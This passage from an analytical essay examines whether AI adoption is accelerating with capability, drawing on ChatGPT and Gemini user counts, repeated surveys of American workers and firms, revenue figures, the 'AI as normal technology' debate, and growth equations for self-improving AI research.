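OpenAI announced its weekly user figures at developer conferences on 6 November 2023, 6 October 2025 and 29 September 2026. Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025) gives the first two, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives the third. The figures for Google's Gemini app come from PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026).

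| Product | Period | Users at start and end | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, weekly users | November 2023 to October 2025 | 100 million to 800 million | 7.7 months |
| ChatGPT, weekly users | October 2025 to September 2026 | 800 million to 1.2 billion | 20 months |
| Gemini app, monthly users | October 2025 to October 2026 | 650 million to 1 billion | 19 months |

If ChatGPT's weekly users had kept doubling every 7.7 months, they would have reached about 2.3 billion by September 2026. Monthly growth rose only from about 30 million users to about 34 million, so the number of users grew roughly linearly while time horizons grew exponentially.

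OpenAI describes the latest figure as "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which might include people who use only its other products. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese news report on the conference, attributes all 1.2 billion to ChatGPT. If some of them use only other products, ChatGPT's user growth slowed even more than the table suggests.

Saturation could explain the slowdown, but only with a surprisingly low ceiling. A logistic curve through the three ChatGPT figures levels off at about 1.4 billion, which would mean the product already has about 85% of the users it will ever have. That estimate is fragile because the curve has three parameters and is fitted to only three points. Changing the last figure to 1.3 billion raises the ceiling to about 1.65 billion. With a ceiling of 8 billion, roughly everyone alive, the log ratio rose by 1.1 a year in the first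 period and by less than 0.5 a year in the second.

Competition probably accounts for part of it. If all 350 million people who joined Gemini had joined ChatGPT instead, ChatGPT would have reached 1.55 billion users and its doubling time would have been about 12 months, still well above 7.7. This assumption overstates Gemini's effect, because many people use both and monthly counts run higher than weekly ones, but it leaves out every other rival.

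These counts are some evidence against the weak form of the claim for breadth of use. Percentage growth is falling, as Young's result implies it would under contagion. The fall could also mean that the people who found early chatbots worth using started quickly, and that the rest need a kind of improvement that time horizons don't measure.

### A repeated survey of American adults

A population survey can show how many people could still adopt AI, which company counts cannot. Since August 2024, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have asked about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 every quarter whether they use generative AI (tools such as ChatGPT that create text, images, audio or video). They recruit people from a paid online panel and weight the answers to match official statistics. The table combines three of their series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*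 (2026), *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026) and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026).

| Survey | Adults who use generative AI | Log of users over non-users | Workers who use it for work | Work hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 44.6% | −0.22 | 33.3% | – |
| November 2024 | 46.3% | −0.15 | 31.0% | 1.4% |
| February 2025 | 48.0% | −0.08 | 32.7% | 1.6% |
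| May 2025 | 51.9% | 0.07 | 35.1% | 1.8% |
| August 2025 | 54.5% | 0.18 | 37.4% | 1.7% |
| November 2025 | 55.9% | 0.24 | 40.7% | 2.0% |
| February 2026 | 57.9% | 0.32 | 43.4% | 2.2% |
| May 2026 | 61.8% | 0.48 | 45.2% | 2.2% |

The log ratio for all adults rose by 0.40 in the year to August 2025 and at the same annual rate over the next nine months, so the trend was close to a straight line. At that slope, going from 10% to 90% adoption would take 11 years, compared with 14 for microwave ovens.

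If the slope had doubled in August 2025, about 69% of adults would have been using generative AI by May 2026, seven percentage points more than the actual figure. Sampling error is much too small to explain that gap, at roughly 1.4 points either way for a sample of this size.

A later starting date makes the test less decisive. If progress sped up only in November 2025, an unchanged slope would give 60.3% by May 2026, and a doubled slope would give 64.6%. The actual figure of 61.8% is closer to the unchanged slope but is also consistent with a modest acceleration. If progress had already sped up before August 2024, the survey began too late to show the change.

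Even so, the slope must have been much steeper before the survey began. Extending it backwards from August 2024 at 0.40 a year implies that 29% of American adults were using generative AI when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, which is far too high. Adoption was therefore fastest in the first year or two, when the models were worst. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% doesn't fit this pattern, but its error is in the opposite direction from the one the claim predicts.

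The result depends on the ceiling, however. If only 70% of adults will ever use generative AI, the slope calculated from the same figures rises from 0.70 to 1.01 a year, because each new user is a larger share of the remaining potential users. Nobody knows whether the ceiling is nearer 70% or 100%, or whether it will move as the models improve.

There is little evidence that the growth of AI use at work has sped up. The log ratio rose by 0.18 in the year to August 2025 and by 0.32 in the next nine months, but nearly all of the contrast comes from the first survey, which found more use at work than either of the next two. If we measure from November 2024 instead, the log ratio rose at a rate of 0.38 a year until August 2025 and 0.43 a year after that, a difference well within sampling error.

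Both series count people who answer yes to the same question, but the product has changed. In 2024 a yes usually meant typing questions into a chatbot. By 2026 it could also mean handing a day's programming to an AI agent, but someone who had moved from one to the other would still count as one user. This is the middle form's objection to counting adopters. A steady slope is therefore less reason to trust the curve as a forecast of AI's effects.

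### How much work people do with AI

If improvement instead leads people to use AI more heavily, the hours they spend using it at work should show this. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which draws on the same survey, reports that the share of American work hours spent using generative AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of workers who had used it for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%. New users therefore account for about three-quarters of the growth in hours.

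In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) find that average weekly hours of use among people who use generative AI for work have been flat since November 2024, while hours of use outside work have risen slightly. They had to exclude the August 2024 survey because the questionnaire's time categories changed afterward.

Time saved also grew at a steady rate, rising 24% between November 2024 and August 2025 and another 24% in the following nine months. At that pace it doubles every 29 months, eight times as long as the time horizon takes. An hour with AI doesn't seem to save more time than it used to. In the FRED Blog's figures, hours saved fell from 39% to 35% of the hours in which people used AI over the period.

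These numbers are stronger evidence against the weak form than the user counts are, because a measure at 6% of its maximum has plenty of room to accelerate. Still, the questionnaire could miss the gains that longer time horizons should bring. It asks workers how many extra hours they would have needed without AI, and the highest option is "more than four". Someone whose AI agent did two days of programming last week gives the same answer as someone who saved five hours. Hours of use have a similar problem, because a person who spends ten minutes instructing an agent that works all night may report only the ten minutes.

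According to IT之家, more than 35 million people a week use ChatGPT Work or OpenAI's programming agent Codex. That is about 3% of OpenAI's weekly users, so most people probably don't work this way yet. The few heavy users could still account for a large part of the work that AI does, and a survey that caps their answers would not show this.

In four surveys from August 2025 to May 2026, Bick and colleagues also asked about individual tasks. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks for that worker's occupation, then asked which ones the worker did and which of those generative AI regularly helped with. Four-fifths of occupations had adoption rates above 20%, but only a sixth exceeded 70%. Among individual tasks, the highest rate was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information.

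Computing jobs had some of the highest rates of use, with 81% of programmers using generative AI at work. This fits the weak form, because programming is where AI has improved most. But the ranking of occupations stayed much the same across the four surveys, and high use among programmers doesn't show that their use grew faster when the models improved faster.

Workers who had already been using generative AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users with similar jobs, a difference equal to about 9% of the average worker's tasks. Some of them may have been keener from the start. But if experience leads people to find more uses, depth of use would keep growing for a while even if the models stopped improving, so a rise in depth would not by itself be evidence that better models caused it.

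### What firms report

Survey estimates of AI use at work vary more widely. According to TechInformed, a Federal Reserve staff note compared three American surveys from late 2025. The Census Bureau found that about 18% of firms used AI. The Bick survey found that about 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and the Atlanta Fed estimated that 78% of the labour force worked for firms that had adopted AI.

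All three estimates could be roughly right. The Census Bureau counts a corner shop and a national bank as one firm each, while the Atlanta estimate counts their employees. A large company can also adopt AI without most of its staff using it.

The Census series is the natural place to look for a change in how fast firms adopt AI, but Gowder notes that the bureau changed its method in late 2025. A speed-up ought to appear at about the same time, so it is hard to distinguish from an effect of the new method.

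Survey wording also affects measured AI use. In February 2026 Gallup asked 23,717 American employees how often they used AI in their jobs. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* reports that half used it at least occasionally and 28% used it daily or several times a week. In that month's Bick survey, work use of generative AI was 43%. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) describes a household survey whose examples of AI include machine learning and voice recognition, which workers may have used for years before ChatGPT. Putting results from different surveys on one graph could easily create a false appearance of acceleration or hide a real one.

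The largest recent survey of executives covers nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) conducted it with central banks between November 2025 and January 2026 and report the results in *Firm Data on AI*. Of the firms surveyed, 69% used AI, most often to generate text. More than two-thirds of the executives used it themselves, for an average of 1.5 hours a week. About nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

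A single survey can't show whether adoption is speeding up, but it can show what executives expect. Only 75% expected their firms to be using AI at some point in the next three years. If they are right, the share of firms using AI is already close to levelling off, and most of the remaining growth will come from firms using it more heavily. They also expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over those three years. That would be a large change from almost nothing so far, but a small one for a technology whose time horizon grows tenfold a year.

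*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of executives at American firms, also found widespread but shallow use. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff, concludes that adoption is growing rapidly among consumers and firms but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The staff finished most of their analysis in June 2026, so neither their review nor the latest Bick survey can show how people have used models released since the summer.

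### Revenue and the work that surveys miss

AI adoption looks very different when measured by revenue. Amodei's figures for Anthropic imply that its revenue grew roughly tenfold in both 2024 and 2025, doubling about every 3.6 months, which matches METR's latest doubling time for time horizons. Carollo and colleagues describe extremely fast growth across AI companies, which now account for a noticeable fraction of the American software industry's output.

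Revenue also understates growth in use when prices are falling. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. If prices fell at the same rate, tenfold revenue growth in a year would mean customers were buying thirty times as much work.

This is the best support in these data for the strong form of the claim, but it is limited. A new company can grow tenfold by taking customers from its rivals. The percentage growth was also roughly steady, as it would be at the start of an ordinary S-curve, rather than rising. Since Amodei's figures stop at the end of 2025, they can't show whether revenue responded to the latest acceleration in AI progress.

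The revenue and survey figures are hard to reconcile with the simple substitution model. A price that falls to a third of its level each year corresponds to an improvement rate m of about 1.1. The log ratio for the share of work hours involving AI rises by about 0.3 a year. This slope should equal σm, so the elasticity σ is about 0.27. With an elasticity below 1, people spend a smaller share of their budgets on a product as it gets cheaper, but Anthropic's customers have spent a larger share.

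The mismatch could arise because human hours are a poor measure of how much work AI does, or because many users have not yet adjusted to what the models can do. One company's worldwide revenue may also poorly reflect AI use in American workplaces.

Counts of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, would include the agent that works all night, but they would not measure useful work. A model that reasons at length before answering can use many times more tokens on the same question, while a better model may need fewer attempts to finish the same job. A rise in tokens could therefore come from more work, longer reasoning or more failed attempts. To compare use with improvement, a researcher would need to know how many jobs of a fixed kind and quality people give AI each month.

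## Whether missing capability or slow organisations holds back AI use

AI progress sped up in 2025 and 2026, while the share of Americans using AI at work kept rising at roughly its earlier pace. Some people think organisations haven't caught up with what AI can do. If so, use should keep growing for years even if AI stops improving. Others think AI still can't do most of what employers need, in which case use should stall soon after AI stops improving, as in a threshold model.

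### The argument that organisations are slow

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that slow organisations hold back AI use. They describe four stages, invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion, but use "diffusion" for the changes organisations make to their procedures and rules to get more out of AI. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan pairs each stage with a measure: benchmarks for invention, studies of how much a product helps its users for innovation, surveys for early adoption, and economic statistics for diffusion. A jump in benchmark scores is direct evidence only about invention.

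In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the slowest change where mistakes can do serious harm. In earlier work they looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts how people will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, and modern machine learning was rare. They also describe a tool that the medical software company Epic built to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

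The sepsis tool is an awkward example because its main problem was that it didn't work. Hospitals that hesitate over a bad product are responding to missing capability. But the faults appeared only when hospitals used the tool, so hospitals have good reason to run a long trial of the next one, even if it is excellent.

Radiology is a better example. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them. The clinic adopted AI readily but did not replace its radiologists with it.

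In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate their view that AI's effects will probably be gradual even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because most of the obstacles lie outside the technology. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm the delay does. They were puzzled when readers took the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 as support for their view, and they say a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't count against it either.

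That is consistent, but it means less evidence could prove them wrong. They admit that many readers find the thesis "almost tautological". The clearest evidence against it would be a heavily regulated industry that reorganised itself around AI within a year or two.

### Comparisons with the personal computer

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI has spread unusually fast. From early survey results, Bick and colleagues estimated that 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that most people used AI so little that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, and that computers cost far more than AI. They think AI may have spread much more slowly than computers did, depending on the measure.

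The objection about price matters if the comparison is meant to show that people now change their habits faster, because many people who wanted a computer in the early 1980s couldn't afford one. But if the comparison is meant to forecast how fast AI will spread, AI's low price is one of the reasons to expect rapid adoption. The objection about hours is better, but evidence that AI adoption was slower would also have to include how many hours people spent on their first computers.

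*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a forum post, rejects the comparison with computers and instead compares AI with social media, search engines and smartphones, which all took off within years. It also points out that a survey of adults leaves out automated use by companies and probably misses the heaviest users. But Narayanan and Kapoor's guide warns against the comparison with social media, because social media, unlike a chatbot, is of little use until other people join.

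They make this point about a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. They think the chart mostly reflects curious people trying something new, and note that a year later ChatGPT had apparently grown only to 200 million. But growth picked up again, and in October 2025, a month after the guide came out, OpenAI announced 800 million weekly users.

Their distinction between deployment and diffusion is better supported. A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT got "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Missing capability can't explain that figure. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so this delay ended because OpenAI changed the product, not because users learned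 new habits.

### Doctors who use ChatGPT anyway

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, while the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. A sepsis tool needs a purchasing decision, IT specialists and training sessions, but a doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT can just open it. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

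Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Different samples and questions probably explain much of the gap between 12% and 76%. For example, a doctor who once looked up a drug interaction might count in one survey but not the other.

Even if the higher figure is right, people can do only so much with AI without telling their employer. A doctor can check a treatment plan with ChatGPT, but can't decide alone to let AI approve the hospital's treatment plans. Individual use of AI could therefore spread quickly through a profession without changing how the profession works.

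Bold firms have more freedom than bold employees, and they can take customers from cautious firms. How soon this matters depends on how much faster the bold firms grow. If they started with 1% of an industry's output, and the ratio of their output to everyone else's rose by 30% a year, they would need about 17 years to reach half the industry. If the ratio doubled every year, they would need between six and seven. AI use could therefore follow an S-curve without any existing organisation changing. This kind of competition works less well for hospitals and schools, where new competitors can't easily open.

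### The argument that AI can't yet do the work

Patel, who interviewed Amodei, thinks missing capability holds back AI use. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he calls slow diffusion "cope", a comforting excuse for what the models can't do. He argues that companies hire people all the time, even though good candidates are hard to identify and a bad hire is expensive. An AI system that could work like a human employee would be easier to take on, because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and a company that liked one copy could start another. Patel also cites the AI researcher Steven Byrnes's argument that skilled immigrants find work in a new country without waiting for its economy to reorganise.

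Patel thinks the main thing missing is the ability to learn on the job. A biologist told Patel about having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner said training a model for that would be easy. But another laboratory might prepare its slides differently and need another model, as would the next small task, whereas a person picks up each task from a little feedback. In an earlier essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel similarly argued that the difficulty of getting humanlike labour out of the models, rather than stodgy management, has kept large companies from transforming their work.

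This is a good argument about a machine that could replace an employee, but it applies less well to the AI that firms can buy now. A reader commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast site objected that useful but unreliable agents could well spread slowly. The reader wrote that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, is by many accounts very useful but would be useless as an autonomous employee. A firm that uses such an agent has to decide which jobs to give it, who checks the results and who takes the blame for mistakes. In that case organisations are slow partly because the AI isn't good enough to fit the way the firm already works, and a better model would require less reorganising.

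The comparison with immigrants also has exceptions. A doctor who moves to the United States usually has to pass exams and repeat years of hospital training before treating patients alone, however good they already are. An AI doctor with every necessary skill would probably meet at least as much resistance.

Patel's other evidence is revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and Patel estimated that AI companies earned about a ten-thousandth as much, which overstates the gap. Anthropic alone earned between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025, so if wages come to $30 trillion, the gap is about 3,000-fold, and smaller once other companies' revenue is included. The gap is still enormous, but revenue could stay low even if AI did much of the work. Patel expects competition between AI companies to remain fierce, and fierce competition pushes prices towards the cost of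 running the models, which may be far below a salary.

Amodei takes a position between the two. Patel put the argument about hiring to him in the part of their Dwarkesh Podcast interview titled "Is diffusion cope?" According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, Amodei replied that adoption is fast but not infinitely fast, and that AI companies still have to do a lot of selling. He guessed that Anthropic's tenfold yearly growth would start to level off during 2026.

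### What each explanation predicts

These positions are easiest to tell apart when AI and organisations stop moving together. The table shows what each implies.

| Position | AI improves and organisations stay as they are | AI stops improving |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Use changes little in most workplaces | Use deepens for years as organisations adapt |
| Patel | Use surges once AI can learn on the job | Use stalls far short of most office work |
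| Amodei | Use follows after a lag | Use grows until the lag has run out |

The AI Futures Project would expect bold users and AI companies to pull ahead of everyone else as AI improves.

AI is still improving, so only the middle column can be tested, and only imperfectly. The faster progress of 2025 and 2026 had little visible effect on how many people used AI or how many hours they used it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Patel can reply that progress on benchmarks was the wrong kind, having already thought in 2025 that models were becoming impressive much faster than they were becoming useful. That may be true, but someone would have to measure on-the-job learning separately, because the argument is circular if low use is the only evidence that a capability is missing.

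Comparing people who have access to the same models avoids this problem. Bick and colleagues find that in most occupations and tasks where some workers use generative AI, fewer than half do. If capability were the only limit, people doing the same work should mostly make the same choice. Scores for how much of a job AI could in principle do also explain only part of the difference in use between occupations.

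Some of this variation could still come from capability. Two technicians with the same job title may work with different slides, and an AI tool might suit only one of them. But that is unlikely to explain why so many people in so many occupations don't use AI for tasks their colleagues use it for. The data also concern AI as an assistant, so Patel could still be right that firms would quickly adopt AI that can fully replace an employee.

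*Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports from a Federal Reserve conference that start-ups are more willing than established companies to let AI develop products and fix bugs by itself. Both kinds of firm can buy the same models, so the difference must lie partly in the firms. A start-up also has fewer customers to lose if the software breaks, and a small new program is easier for AI to work on than 20 years of code.

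### Whether AI speeds up its own adoption

The strong form of the claim about AI and S-curves is that better AI also removes the obstacles to using AI. Most of the available evidence concerns software. Max Levchin, who runs the lending company Affirm, told the same conference that AI had made its engineers five times as productive and cut the cost of new features by 80%. These two figures are one finding, since an engineer who works five times as fast needs a fifth of the time for each feature. The forum post *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that Claude Code has written about 90% of its own code.

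Connecting AI to a company's databases or replacing an old program is software work too, so it should also be getting cheaper. But software is usually only part of an installation. Suppose a project takes a year, with four months of programming and eight months of legal review, staff training and changes to people's jobs. If AI made the programming five times as fast, the project would take 8.8 months, and even with instantaneous programming it would take eight. AI would also have to shorten those eight months for each new model to spread noticeably faster than the last.

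AI might reduce some of the organisational obstacles to its own adoption. An AI system could draft the security documents or teach employees how to use it. GPT-5's automatic model selection is a small example of a product that requires less of its users. The AI Futures Project also expects AI to influence regulation, eventually helping AI companies persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. It notes that 51% of government employees in a recent survey used AI at least several times a week. This is evidence that officials use AI, but not that they have relaxed any rules because of it.

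There are also signs that installing AI still takes a lot of human work that the models can't do. OpenAI employs "forward deployed engineers", who work inside customers' businesses. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide describes how these engineers worked with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised advice about pesticides.

All of this evidence is indirect. A better test would compare how long similar firms took to install similar systems in 2024 and in 2026, and how long each step took. If the legal and training steps took as long in 2026 as in 2024, AI would have sped up only the part of adoption that was already easiest to automate.

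### Why economists expect slow growth anyway

The Federal Reserve held a conference in November 2026 to advise a task force on productivity and jobs. The programme for the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026) lists the economists Nick Bloom, Jonathan Levin and Cecilia Rouse on a panel about how AI will reshape the economy. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) reports advice close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. It also describes AI use as "wide but shallow". That agrees with the surveys but doesn't settle the cause, because use would also be shallow if AI could help a little with many jobs but do hardly any of them completely.

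The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who co-leads the task force, blamed the law. He told the conference that industries such as health care, education and housing "are not legally allowed to have rapid change", so AI may do little for growth in much of the economy. Health care is still adopting some AI, though. Erik Wexler, head of the hospital system Providence, said that software that transcribes appointments was saving some doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day. This seems to be another tool that a hospital can adopt without changing who practises medicine.

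Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, and point to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But they consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% or 5% as a more reasonable baseline, which would still double the economy in about 15 years.

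In their view, five things would all have to happen for growth to reach double digits:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending a large share of their money on what AI produces.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

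Only the first condition is mainly about the speed of adoption, so growth could disappoint even if firms adopted AI overnight. To illustrate the second, suppose half of all spending goes on goods that AI can produce, and their output grows by 20% a year while everything else grows by 1%. The economy grows by about 10.5%. As those goods get cheaper, spending shifts to things AI can't make cheaper, such as land or live performances. If the goods AI can produce fall to a fifth of spending, growth drops to 4.8%, even though AI is improving production just as fast as before.

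The conditions aren't independent, though. If AI automated research, for example, it would probably also become better at automating other work. If meeting one condition makes the others more likely, requiring all five makes double-digit growth look less likely than it is.

Moll and Imas have also bet that growth in American GDP per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. Growth of 12% would win them the bet but contradict their main claim.

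The economist Tyler Cowen made a related argument to Patel in January 2025. He said that as intelligence becomes cheap, other inputs limit production, and that much of the economy consists of slow-moving sectors such as government and health care. He guessed that AI would add about half a percentage point to annual growth. The effect on productivity so far appears small, according to Carollo and colleagues, who think the recent pickup in American productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI's spread.

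### Progress inside the laboratory

Slow adoption elsewhere may not matter much for how fast AI itself improves. The AI Futures Project argues that the companies developing AI are its most important adopters. They face little regulation, their staff know the models better than anyone, and they start using new versions immediately. If AI can do AI research, a few companies could produce rapid progress while slower organisations, such as hospitals, are still testing AI tools.

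The usual adoption data would barely register AI use inside the leading AI companies. If those companies employ 10,000 Americans, out of roughly 200 million adults of working age, a survey of 5,000 people will most likely include none of them. An adoption curve also counts every user equally, which is reasonable for microwave ovens but not for AI if one research group's use of it affects every later model.

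Whether a laboratory can improve AI without the outside world depends on the task. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which took about 20 years to develop. AlphaZero could test its moves on a computer, while Waymo had to test its cars on real streets, one trial at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor think that most valuable work is more like driving, and that each round of improvement therefore has to wait for people to use the last one.

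The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. Waymo's long trials may therefore reflect how inefficiently current AI learns from experience, and better AI could need much less of it. Programming and mathematics are already closer to chess because their answers can be checked. It is unclear whether an AI system that becomes extremely good at those subjects could then learn medicine or management from relatively few cases.

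Narayanan and Kapoor don't think faster research would change their conclusion, because they expect people and institutions to limit what AI does after it leaves the laboratory. They concede in a footnote to the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself. Their argument is strongest for effects that require millions of people to change how they work, and weaker for those that require only a government, an army or one company to act.

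Laboratories depend on adoption for money. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei is confident of soon achieving "a country of geniuses" in a data centre, but spends more cautiously than some competitors because even a slight miscalculation could ruin Anthropic. For example, a company with $10 billion in revenue might order enough computing power for tenfold growth. If revenue grew only fivefold, the company would have $50 billion to pay for computing meant to serve $100 billion of business. If customers adopt AI more slowly than expected, its developers will have less money to train the next model, unless investors cover the difference.

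## Growth equations for a technology that improves itself

The strong form of the claim about S-curves has two halves: AI speeds up its own improvement, and it speeds up its own adoption. Economists and computer scientists have written equations for the first half. The usual starting point is

dA/dt = kAʳ.

Here A is a measure of AI's capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a constant. The exponent r measures how strongly present capability feeds into further progress. (All three letters had other meanings in earlier sections.)

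If r is 1, growth is exponential and the doubling time never changes. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential because each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, growth is singular. Each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings take a finite total time, so growth would reach infinity at a finite date if the equation kept holding.

Solving the equation shows that each doubling takes 2¹⁻ʳ times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes two years.

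| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time until A is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 150 years | never |
| 1 | 1 | 20 years | never |
| 1.1 | 0.93 | 14.9 years | 29.9 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 6.6 years | 6.8 years |
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.0 years | 4 years |

People who use these equations generally treat the date when the curve reaches infinity as a sign that the model must break down before then. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) describes a famous example from 1960, when von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve had matched the past well, but population growth started to slow within about a decade of their paper.

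### How diminishing returns can still give r above 1

One might expect r to be below 1 for research, since the easy discoveries come first. The economist Charles Jones built this into a model of how ideas accumulate:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers get in one another's way and duplicate work. β is positive because each advance makes the next one harder to find. The exponent on A, 1 − β, is therefore less than 1, so growth is slower than exponential if the number of researchers stays the same.

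The answer changes if AI does the research. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the step, which Tom Davidson and colleagues used in a recent working paper. They let A stand for AI's computational efficiency, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power, C. The research workforce is then L = CA, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives

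dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

With computing power held fixed, r is 1 + λ − β. Growth is therefore singular whenever λ is greater than β, even though both kinds of diminishing returns still apply.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. With a fixed human workforce the exponent is 0.6, but with AI researchers it is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which raises the percentage growth rate by 52%. New ideas also become harder to find, which lowers the rate by 24%, so growth ends up about 15% faster. If β were 0.8 instead, the exponent with AI researchers would be 0.8, and each doubling would slow growth by about 13%. A modest error in either λ or β can change the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown, and Ord warns that measurements of AI progress are too rough to settle borderline cases.

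The derivation also assumes that AI supplies all the research labour. Because A is efficiency, growth in A gives a laboratory more or faster copies of the same researcher, but not cleverer ones. Ord suggests that "labour explosion" would be a more accurate name. If the AI can't do some essential part of research, running more copies of it won't get that part done.

### Growth that comes in steps

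In the equations so far, every tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next. But a laboratory has to design, train and test a model before the model can help to build its successor. Ord shows that the length of this cycle, called the generation time, changes which kinds of growth are possible.

Suppose each generation takes a year and raises capability from A to A + A². Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 after five years. The yearly growth rate starts at 100% and keeps rising, so capability eventually overtakes every exponential. But it never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of steps, each of finite size, happen before any given date. The continuous version, dA/dt = A², would reach infinity after one year, when the stepwise version has only reached 2.

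Continuous equations can also produce faster-than-exponential growth that doesn't reach infinity in a finite time, but only in a narrow range of cases. One is dA/dt = A log A, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred for this reason. With steps of fixed length, faster-than-exponential growth never reaches infinity in a finite time.

Singular growth becomes possible again if the steps get shorter. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth generation and ΔAₙ the capability it adds. Ord proves that A becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if,

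ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite.

The first condition allows infinitely many generations to fit into a limited time, and the second ensures that their gains don't level off. A laboratory that fails one can't make up for it by doing better on the other.

If the nth generation of a technology lasts 1/n of a year, the total length of the generations has no limit. About 12,000 generations fit into the first ten years and about 270 million into the first twenty. Because no finite period contains infinitely many, there is no singularity, however much each generation adds. If the first generation lasts a year and each later one is instead 10% shorter than the last, all of them fit into ten years, and capability becomes infinite by then even if each generation adds just one unit.

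Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time, which also depends on how much each generation adds. Suppose a laboratory releases one model a year, and successive models multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5, and would approach zero if the pattern continued. But the generation time would still be a year, so capability would not become infinite in a finite time.

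Most published measures of AI progress, including METR's measure of time horizons, are doubling times. A doubling time can fall because generations get shorter, because each generation brings larger gains, or both. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, also notes that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily shorten the next. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times.

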